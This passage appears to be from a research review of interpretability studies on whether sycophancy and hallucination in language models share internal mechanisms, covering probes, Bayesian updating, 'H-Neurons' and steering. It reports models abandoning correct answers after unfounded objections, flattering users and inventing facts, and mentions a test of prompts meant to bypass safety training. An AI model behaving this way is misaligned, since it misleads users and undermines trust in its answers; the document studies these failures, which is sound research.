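If a model registers an error and then gives in, something must cause it to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a "capitulation direction" just before the model replied to a challenge. For each question, they compared conversations in which the model gave in with ones in which it held firm, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. They scored each question using a direction computed from other questions.

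Before running the test, they decided that a usable direction would need an AUROC of at least 0.70. The best scores were 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. Only Qwen's exceeded the threshold they set using shuffled labels, and by less than 0.01. They had planned to remove the direction and observe the effect only if it reached 0.70, so they did not run that experiment.

This seems to conflict with the results of Genadi and colleagues, whose probes detected sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B with up to 99.6% accuracy. The larger model may have a clearer signal, but the examples also differed. Genadi and colleagues included the model's second reply, so a probe could distinguish "My apologies" from "I understand your doubt", while Aamir and Bin Adil's probes were given no reply.

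*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that a difference-in-means vector computed from paired replies steered a model's tendency to give in on MMLU questions. The vector worked best when the replies contained an explicit statement, such as an apology for the mistake or a refusal to change the answer. It can therefore cause capitulation, perhaps by making the model start to express agreement. This is compatible with finding no clear sign of the decision before the reply begins.

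The null result is compatible with the model registering the error. A small model could represent the user's claim as false in every conversation, whether or not it later gives in. A probe for giving in would then find nothing, because the signal would be the same in both cases.

### Sentences that commit a model to agreement

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the change as it happens. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used school science questions that each model answered correctly more than half the time without pressure. A user first mentioned a personal connection to the topic or uncertainty about it, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

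To find the sentences that mattered, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence $s_k$ and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the resulting drop in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{before } s_k) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{after } s_k)$$

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.6. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of sycophantic responses contained a sentence that changed the share of correct continuations by at least 0.5 in either direction, compared with 13% of correct responses.

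In one example, the question was what happens where tectonic plates meet. The user, whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami, suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first gave a higher probability to the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, with a log probability ratio of 5.4. Then it wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's answer, and the ratio fell to −2.4. In this case the model clearly favoured the right answer before it switched, which the averages in the other studies can't show.

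Probes were 74–85% accurate at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to a correct answer, where guessing would give 50%. In Llama, they did 15 percentage points better than a classifier that saw only the words. In Falcon-H1R-7B, a hybrid transformer, the word-based classifier did 9 points better than the probes, so the probes showed nothing there beyond what was in the text.

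Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and is not determined by the prompt. Their results support this best in Llama, where a probe at the end of the prompt was 55% accurate and one at the anchor was 73% accurate. In the smallest model, the figures were 68% and 77%, so about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing was already present before the model started to reason.

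They also suggest that sycophancy requires the model to actively suppress its knowledge, and that this leaves a trace. In all four models, sycophantic anchors were easier to distinguish from neutral sentences than correct anchors were, although in three of them the gap was only 3 to 6 percentage points. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not intervene on the activations. The trace could equally come from reasoning that leads the model to accept the user's answer. By the end, the model might no longer represent that answer as false, even if it had favoured the right one a few sentences earlier.

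## Confidence when the user disagrees

A model that gives way to a user may have been unsure of its answer from the start. This may help explain how the same model can be too sure of its first answer and too quick to drop it, which seems contradictory. In the Tarrow exchange, the model states 99% confidence in a birthday, then abandons it after one unexplained objection. These steps can't both be reasonable. If the model had good grounds for 99% confidence, the objection should barely have changed it. If its real chance of being right was nearer 2%, dropping the date was sensible and the mistake was stating 99%.

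### What an objection justifies

Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two possible answers, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions prefers the other. If the model is right, the chance that this user disagrees is 0.4. If the model is wrong, it is 0.6. As long as the two make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

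When a user disagrees, the model should become a little less confident but keep its answer. If there are only two possible answers, it should switch only if the user's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the same user repeats the objection without a new reason, the model's confidence should stay where it was after the first objection, because the evidence hasn't changed.

The size of the update is easier to judge in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This user's objection justifies a drop of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, whatever the model's starting confidence:

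| Confidence after the objection | Drop in log-odds | Relative to the justified drop |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (insufficient) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 73% (justified) | 0.41 | 1 |
| 50% (excessive) | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 30% (excessive, and the answer changes) | 2.23 | 5.5 |

How far confidence should fall depends on the set-up. If there are four options and the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, an objection that names another option would justify lowering confidence to about 65%. A model also rarely has good information about how reliable a user is, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates, not as a description of how models work.

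### Stubborn and easily moved

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested models against this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, the model has no memory of an answer that isn't in its prompt, so hiding the answer removes any commitment to it.

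The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its logits, then corrected it to match accuracy. The correction was large, reducing a raw probability of about 99% relative to the other option to 80%.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid that answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Copying the displayed answer doesn't explain why Gemma kept it more often. On an easy task, Gemma changed a wrong answer displayed as its own 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. Displaying the answer no longer had this effect when the prompt attributed it to a different model.

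With its answer hidden, Gemma was much too responsive to disagreement. The table compares the confidence it needed to keep its answer at least half the time with the confidence that Bayes' rule requires:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Required by Bayes' rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When Gemma was less than 77% sure, it usually changed its answer if an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. Gemma would also usually have switched in the worked example, where the model is 80% sure and the objector is right 60% of the time.

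On average across all levels of accuracy, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule implies it should, while agreement changed it 1.1 times as much. Part of that gap may come from measuring confidence as a probability, since a model that is 80% sure can gain at most 20 percentage points but can lose 80. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the asymmetry doesn't fit simple sycophancy, which should exaggerate the effect of agreement as well.

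The two errors partly cancel when they occur together. This table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure:

| Adviser | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The right-hand column corresponds to an ordinary chat, where the model can see its earlier answer. In that condition, Gemma was slightly too confident on average even after an objection. By the paper's estimate, disagreement still had twice its proper effect there, but only after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for two opposing biases than for a model that loses its confidence when criticized. The advice also came from another model, and a user's disagreement might have more or less effect.

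### Whether unsure models give way more often

Kumaran and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often when their initial confidence was lower. Other evidence comes from studies in which the user makes the suggestion.

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) provide only indirect evidence on this question in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. They measured how users' suggestions changed models' accuracy, and how well token probabilities and stated confidence then predicted whether the final answer was right. Wrong suggestions reduced Mixtral 8x22B's accuracy by 38 percentage points when it forecast how conversations would end, but by only 7 points on question answering. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 45 and 16 points, respectively. The researchers suspect forecasts are more vulnerable because the outcome is inherently uncertain. However, the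 two tasks differ in other ways, and the study didn't compare questions by the model's initial confidence.

The same experiments show that models weigh a user's own doubt poorly. A wrong suggestion lowered Qwen2-72B's forecasting performance by 20.2 points when the user claimed to be about 80% sure, and by 17.4 points when the user claimed to be about 20% sure. On a yes-or-no question, a suggestion with a 20% chance of being right is evidence for the opposite answer, so the model should have moved away from it.

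Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, made the direct comparison in seven models, including GPT-5.4. They asked each question up to 100 times and recorded whether the answer ever varied. They then offered the model a new, wrong option and asked it to switch or stay. The table gives the average rate of switching:

| Questions | Answer never varied | Answer varied |
|---|---|---|
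| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The effect of uncertainty differed greatly between models. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 7% of the questions it answered consistently and 77% of those it answered inconsistently. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B changed its answer about 5% of the time, whether or not it had answered consistently.

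Initial uncertainty therefore predicts switching in most of these models, but it doesn't account for most of it. When Guo and colleagues excluded every question on which a model's answer varied, the average switching rate on diagnosis fell only from 31.3% to 29.0%. They call what remains "pure sycophancy", which is too strong. An answer with a 1% probability would fail to appear in 100 samples more than a third of the time, so a model can answer consistently without being certain. Their main prompt also only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that the user believed it. Switching was generally more common when the user endorsed the option, and more common still when the prompt attributed it to an expert.

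### Why uncertainty has to be held fixed

Two models can give a user's objection the same weight and still differ in how often they change their answers. If both lower their log-odds by 1 after any objection, a model that is usually 95% sure of its answers drops to about 87% and never switches, while one that is usually 60% sure drops to about 36% and always switches. A benchmark that counts changed answers would rate the second model as extremely sycophantic and the first as not sycophantic at all.

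Differences in question difficulty may help explain why published rates of changed answers vary so much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed 4–11% of answers, and insisting on a false claim changed 15–34%. We can't tell how much of the difference reflects deference without knowing how confident the models were at the start.

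Like question difficulty, uncertainty could make sycophancy and hallucination coincide without a shared mechanism. It also affects comparisons between models. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also accepted information from credible sources less often (27% against 98%), and half the suggestions in this test were correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that Opus 5 may simply hold its first answers more strongly. To control for this, they compared the same model under different instructions. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models follow reliable sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models).

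The researchers found a similar connection inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They selected 1,000 weights using only examples of sycophancy, and setting those weights to zero also made the models less likely to accept a credible correction. When they selected weights using examples of deference to reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples. This suggests that the two behaviours share some of their mechanisms but not all of them.

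### Counterfactual measures of excessive updating

Instead of counting changed answers, researchers can ask what the model would have said if the user had taken a different position. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add opposite hints to the same question and compare how often the model gives a reference answer, such as "yes":

$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user hints yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user hints no})}$$

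Adding a tiny constant to both probabilities avoids division by zero. If the model answers "yes" 60% of the time after one hint and 30% after the other, $S$ is 0.30. A model that ignores the hints scores zero. Most scores in the six models tested were positive, although Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move against confident users on contested questions.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how strongly ordinary prose supports a claim. It uses other language models to estimate the probability of the claim implied by a user's message and by the reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means that replies move a fifth as far as users do. In August 2026, the leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation, and from 17 to 70 when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted.

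Neither measure separates excessive from justified updating, because both count any movement towards the user. In the worked example, a user who sounded 95% sure would justify a Pander Score of about 14. Botas and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing claims on which a user is unlikely to know more than the model, and by removing messages that contain new evidence.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named person's opinion as a control, then with the same opinion from the user. GPT-4o-mini shifted towards the user's opinion by 0.40 in log-odds, and 0.32 of that shift also appeared when the opinion came from someone else. Llama-3.2-3B shifted by 0.55, but only when the opinion came from the user. Apparent sycophancy can therefore be mostly a response to opinions in general in one model and mostly deference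 to the user in another.

Atwell and colleagues also elicit the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule and check whether the user's opinion moves the model towards or away from the Bayesian answer. The opinion often reduced the error of models that had reacted too little to other evidence, which they attribute to luck rather than better reasoning. But their Bayesian answer gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence.

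### Confidence signals after an objection

These measures describe outputs. For the internal side, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four signals through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. One was a probe trained to predict whether the model's first answer was right, which Tran then left unchanged. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones before and after a user argued for a wrong answer:

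| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

*The figures are AUROCs.*

Confidence is therefore not a single quantity that a user's objection raises or lowers. The probe's score rose even when the model repeated a wrong answer, so in this model the score seems to track whichever answer the model keeps. That pattern also held on new questions in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models.

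When told only "I think that's wrong," Qwen changed 71 correct answers to wrong ones and only 12 wrong answers to correct ones. Aamir and Bin Adil found a similar imbalance in their two small models, which changed about 42% of their correct answers to wrong ones but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. Correcting an answer is harder because the model has to find the one right answer, but these results give little reason to check a model's work by objecting to it.

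Tran did not intervene on any of these signals. None of the studies covered here altered a confidence circuit or direction and then had a user disagree, though such a study may exist. The closest work steers confidence within a single turn. In one experiment Tran describes, steering Gemma models along a direction for stated confidence changed whether they answered.

The missing experiment could use existing methods:

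1. Sample each question many times, and group the questions by the model's initial log-odds and by whether its answer is right.
2. Find one direction for stated confidence and another for actual accuracy, using different questions.
3. Steer along each direction before the user replies, with random directions of equal strength as a control, and measure the log-odds again, since steering may already have changed them.
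4. Have the user express doubt, name a wrong answer or name the right one. In a control conversation, the user only asks the model to repeat its answer.
5. Compare the drop in log-odds with and without steering.

If steering changed only the confidence the model states, the circuit that inflates that number would have little to do with resistance to users. If steering raised the initial log-odds of the model's answer but an objection still subtracted the same amount, the model would switch less often, but its deference would be unchanged. The best evidence that confidence and deference share a mechanism would be a smaller drop in log-odds after an objection, from the same starting point, provided that the model still accepted correct objections. Researchers could also run the reverse test by silencing the heads that respond to a user's doubt and checking whether the model's confidence changes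 when nobody has objected.

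## Neurons linked to both hallucination and compliance

The strongest case for a common cause of hallucination and sycophancy comes from *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found a small set of neurons whose activity helps to predict when a model will state a false answer. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth, safety or integrity.

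### How the researchers found the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without ever declining to answer. They used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name.

The researchers then scored how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token:

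$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

$h_t^{(j)}$ is the vector that neuron $j$ adds at token $t$, and $h_t$ is the total output of the feed-forward part of the neuron's layer. If the total is (3, 4), with length 5, and the neuron adds (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, the score is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A very active neuron can score low if its output weights are small. The researchers averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

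A logistic regression then estimated the probability of a hallucination from the scores $x_j$ of all the neurons:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j \theta_j x_j}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\theta_j$ by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They trained the classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from those of correct answers and from all other tokens. The second comparison helps exclude neurons that are active throughout a response.

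The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were 0.002% of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons, or about nine.

### Detection in six models

The table shows how often the classifiers identified hallucinations correctly. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each test set contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, so guessing would score 50%.

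| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
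| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Llama-3.1-8B is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons do better than random neurons in every model and setting. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, its classifier was right only 43.1% of the time. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because giving every response the same label would have scored 50%. In this model, the neurons that marked wrong trivia answers didn't mark false claims about invented things.

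The high scores on invented entities are also hard to interpret. Any factual answer to a question about an invented entity is false, so the faithful responses were presumably refusals. The classifiers may therefore have only distinguished answers from refusals. Even a classifier using random neurons was right 80.9% of the time in Mistral-7B.

The advantage over random neurons may depend on using so few. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the two did equally well by about 300. In Llama, a classifier using 500 random neurons from the best layer had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. The information was spread over much of the layer, so a classifier can work with a few neurons even if the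 signal isn't confined to them.

H-Neurons also depend on the task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of question in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind used in training and 0.563 on the others. However, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors in classifying the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, which need not involve inventing anything. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a universal signal of error than against a common signal for invented facts. Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar reasoning, but both tests were multiple-choice, and the shared format may also explain it.

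### Scaling the neurons from zero to three times

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ while the model ran:

$$z_j' = \alpha z_j, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 3$$

A factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples it. The researchers measured four kinds of compliance:

| Test | What counted as compliance |
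|---|---|
| False premises | Answering a question about, for example, cat feathers without correcting the premise |
| Misleading context | Giving an answer that follows false information in the prompt |
| Unjustified doubt | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
| Harmful requests | Giving harmful help when a prompt tries to bypass the model's safety training |

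Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 (neurons silenced) to 3 (their activity tripled) increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

The increase was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rose at first and then fell as the neurons were amplified further. In some models, compliance with false premises and harmful requests dipped at intermediate amplification strengths. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range.

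### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues propose that inventing an answer is one form of a more general tendency to do what the user seems to want. A user who asks a question expects an answer, and a made-up one meets that expectation. Accepting a false premise, giving in to an objection and helping with a harmful request are other forms of the same tendency. If H-Neurons promote it, changing them should alter behaviour well beyond factual questions, and it did. In the Tarrow exchange, the same neurons might make the model more likely both to supply a birthday and to accept the user's 1845.

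The researchers also argue that the neurons originate in pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next word. They took the classifiers from the post-trained models and applied them, without retraining, to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was above chance in all six base models, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the Mistral models. The researchers attribute this early origin to next-word prediction, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, and cite statistical arguments that pre-training makes some hallucination unavoidable.

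They then compared each neuron's weights before and after post-training and ranked the neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A random set would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged 0.97, so they were among the neurons that changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models, the reported averages were only above 0.58, a much weaker tendency.

These results support an early origin for the signal that predicts false answers. They don't show that the neurons promoted compliance before post-training, because Gao and colleagues report scaling them only in the post-trained models. Post-training could have connected an existing signal to compliance without changing the neurons, just as it may have connected refusal to the features for known and unknown names.

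### What the selection favours

Gao and colleagues chose their examples in a way that makes it hard to tell what the H-Neurons represent. If a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, it probably hasn't learned the answer, so the neurons could be responding to unfamiliar subjects or poorly supported answers. The examples also exclude every question the model sometimes declined, so the only errors included are on questions it always answered.

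Compliance hardly varies in these examples, because the model answers every question, whether rightly or wrongly. To find neurons for over-compliance more directly, researchers could take questions that the model can't answer and compare the cases where it invents an answer with those where it refuses. The questions in both groups would be equally unfamiliar to the model, but it would have complied in only one group.

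The selection also leaves out the hallucinations most like factual sycophancy, those in which the model knows the right answer but gives another. The sycophancy test starts from a correct answer, so neurons selected using one kind of error affected a different kind. This could be evidence of a general tendency to comply, but uncertainty could explain it instead.

If the neurons signal that an answer has little support, amplifying them could make a model less sure of answers it knows. The model would then change its answers more often when a user objects, even if it gave the user's opinion no extra weight, as with the confident and unsure models compared earlier. This would also explain greater compliance with misleading context, but it doesn't readily explain the increase in compliance with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues did not measure how scaling the neurons changed the models' confidence.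 That measurement would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### When following the context is correct

To test how models respond to misleading context, Gao and colleagues used FaithEval, a benchmark that gives a model a false passage and asks questions about it. FaithEval is designed to test whether models stay faithful to the passage, so it counts answers that follow the false information as correct. Gao and colleagues used this accuracy score as a measure of over-compliance.

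Following a false prompt can reasonably be seen as an error, if the model accepts a false claim about Marie Curie as fact, or as correct behavior, if it is only reporting what a document says about her. But if hallucinations include statements that depart from the supplied document, amplifying H-Neurons reduced that kind of hallucination while increasing others. It would be more accurate to say that amplifying them made models rely more on the prompt, which is harmful only when the prompt is wrong.

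The sycophancy test has a similar problem. It counts only changes from right answers to wrong ones, so the reported compliance rate can't show whether amplifying the neurons made models more likely to change any answer after an objection, or only right answers.

### Random neurons and the missing effect on hallucination

Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection, but they report no experiment that amplified random neurons. Some of the rise in compliance could therefore have come from disturbing the model in general, rather than from amplifying H-Neurons in particular. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of neurons linked to invented references, includes a random-neuron control for suppression, which silences the same number of random neurons and repeats the test five times.

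Vaddi and Vaddi applied the same scaling to H-Neurons and to random neurons in three models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling the random neurons had practically no effect on the error rate, so tripling the activations of a few neurons doesn't necessarily cause much damage. But Vaddi and Vaddi didn't match the random neurons to the H-Neurons by the size of their contributions. Unless contribution scores are first put on a common scale, the penalty in Gao and colleagues' classifier can favour neurons with large contributions, because these need only small weights.

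The more serious problem for the hypothesis is that the H-Neurons also had almost no effect on errors. Silencing them raised the error rate on the same kind of question by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues got a similar result when they steered neurons that predicted medical hallucinations. Steering these neurons shifted the models' output slightly more than steering random ones did (0.012 against 0.008), but the difference could have been due to chance. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, although some had too few hallucinations for a reliable test.

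If the same neurons cause both hallucination and sycophancy, changing them should affect both. These null results instead suggest that H-Neurons help to detect hallucinations but have little influence on them, and that their influence on compliance is a separate effect. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behaviour.

The hypothesis could still be true despite these results, because it predicts that a less compliant model will attempt fewer answers, not that it will know more, and many of the questions required the model to choose from fixed options. Gao and colleagues' false-premise test comes closer to measuring whether a model will refrain from answering, because a model that describes cat feathers is inventing facts it could have declined to supply. The best evidence that H-Neurons link hallucination to sycophancy therefore comes from questions with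 false premises, not from ordinary factual errors.

### Five checks and a replication

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeats the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. It proposes five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. The results for Gemma were:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that the classifier did not select | 19 of 22 selected neurons had a close substitute (correlation above 0.7) |
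| Stability when the training examples are resampled | Average overlap of 0.45–0.69 between the selected sets, where 1 means identical |
| Agreement with a classifier that doesn't force most weights to zero | 0–25% of the selected neurons also ranked at the top |
| Effect of silencing the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472, against 0.482 for the random neurons |
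| Overlap between datasets | 4 neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ, 1 by TriviaQA and Natural Questions, none by BioASQ and Natural Questions |

Detection held up well in Gemma on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.81) and BioASQ (0.97), but less well on Natural Questions (0.63). A classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.87 on BioASQ without retraining. The signal therefore transfers between these sets of factual questions, even though the selected neurons are mostly different.

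That can happen when neurons are close substitutes. If the activations of neurons A and B almost always rise and fall together, the classifier can select either one and detect hallucinations equally well. Silencing A is also a weak test, because B may supply much of the same signal. Tripling A's activation can still change the model's behaviour, because B doesn't cancel the increase.

Silencing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, although it might be expected to raise accuracy if these neurons caused false answers. Silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, a difference of only 1 point. The study describes the effect as significant and larger than the random baseline, but its significance test compared the silenced model with the unaltered one, not with the random control. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

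Two details of the replication's method make the fall in accuracy weaker evidence against the over-compliance hypothesis. The replication counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious could lose points for declining questions it would have answered correctly and gain none for declining questions where it would have invented an answer. Gao and colleagues also chose the strength of their penalty partly to preserve TriviaQA performance when they silenced the neurons, whereas the replication used a fixed strength. Counting refusals before and after silencing would show whether the model had become less willing to answer or only less accurate.

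The replication did not test sycophancy, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding most relevant to a common cause. It also did not test general ability, so it is unknown whether silencing the neurons damaged other skills. Its results make it unlikely that Gemma 3 4B has a unique set of "hallucination neurons". If there is a common cause, it probably involves a larger group of correlated neurons or a direction that many of them contribute to.

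### Different patterns for sycophancy and refusal failure

If over-compliance is a single tendency, giving in to users and helping with harmful requests should have something in common inside a model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these failures in Gemma 2 2B. They sorted sparse autoencoder features into 270 "parcels", groups of features that respond to similar texts, and used a language model to describe what each parcel does. They measured which parcels were more active in good responses than in faulty ones.

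When the model failed to refuse a harmful request, parcels associated with planning and practical action became more active, while those associated with legal and moral evaluation became less active. Sycophantic feedback on users' arguments, poems and mathematical solutions instead involved less activity in parcels for social norms and moral judgement, and more in one labelled "Self-Pride Recognition". Sun and colleagues interpret the failure to refuse as a shift from control to carrying out instructions, and the sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent judgement.

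The patterns partly overlapped. The "Legal-Moral Evaluation" parcel was less active in both failed refusals and sycophancy, but the difference was 105 units for failed refusals and only 4.5 for sycophancy. These two failures also had larger differences in parcels that a language model had classified as controlling behaviour, whereas hallucination had larger differences in parcels classified as representing beliefs. In this respect, sycophancy was closer to failed refusal than to hallucination. However, activity associated with verification was weaker in both sycophantic and hallucinated responses.

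The pattern for hallucination also varied between datasets. The parcel for identifying countries was more active in hallucinated than in truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but less active in hallucinated answers on Natural Questions, which asks direct factual questions. A set of neurons that predicts one kind of hallucination could therefore miss another kind, or even wrongly indicate that a hallucinated answer is truthful.

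These differences are weaker evidence about causes than they may seem, because Sun and colleagues averaged activity over the words of each response, and a refusal contains different words from a set of instructions. Feedback on a user's poem is also closer to praise than to the factual sycophancy that Gao and colleagues measured. A few neurons that act earlier could still contribute to both failures, even if most of the later activity differs.

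Steering suggests that the patterns capture failed refusals better than sycophancy. Sun and colleagues adjusted separate sets of parcels for the two failures. In Gemma 2 2B, adjusting the parcels linked to failed refusals raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. Adjusting those linked to sycophancy reduced sycophantic feedback only from 59.1% to 57.3%, and sycophantic answers to factual questions from 28.4% to 26.4%.

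## Whether steering against one failure changes the others

If two failures share a mechanism, steering against one should usually change the other too. Such side effects don't prove a shared mechanism, but they matter to engineers, who need to know what else steering will change.

### Vectors for character traits

Many researchers now steer with persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

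1. Researchers write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. The model responds to a set of questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that don't meet a threshold on both.
4. They average the activations over the remaining responses of each kind and subtract one average from the other.

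This is a difference-in-means direction, but the model produces the examples on request, so the method works for any trait that researchers can describe. However, the examples come from a model told to flatter or fabricate, which may differ from what happens when a model gives in to a user or invents a date unprompted.

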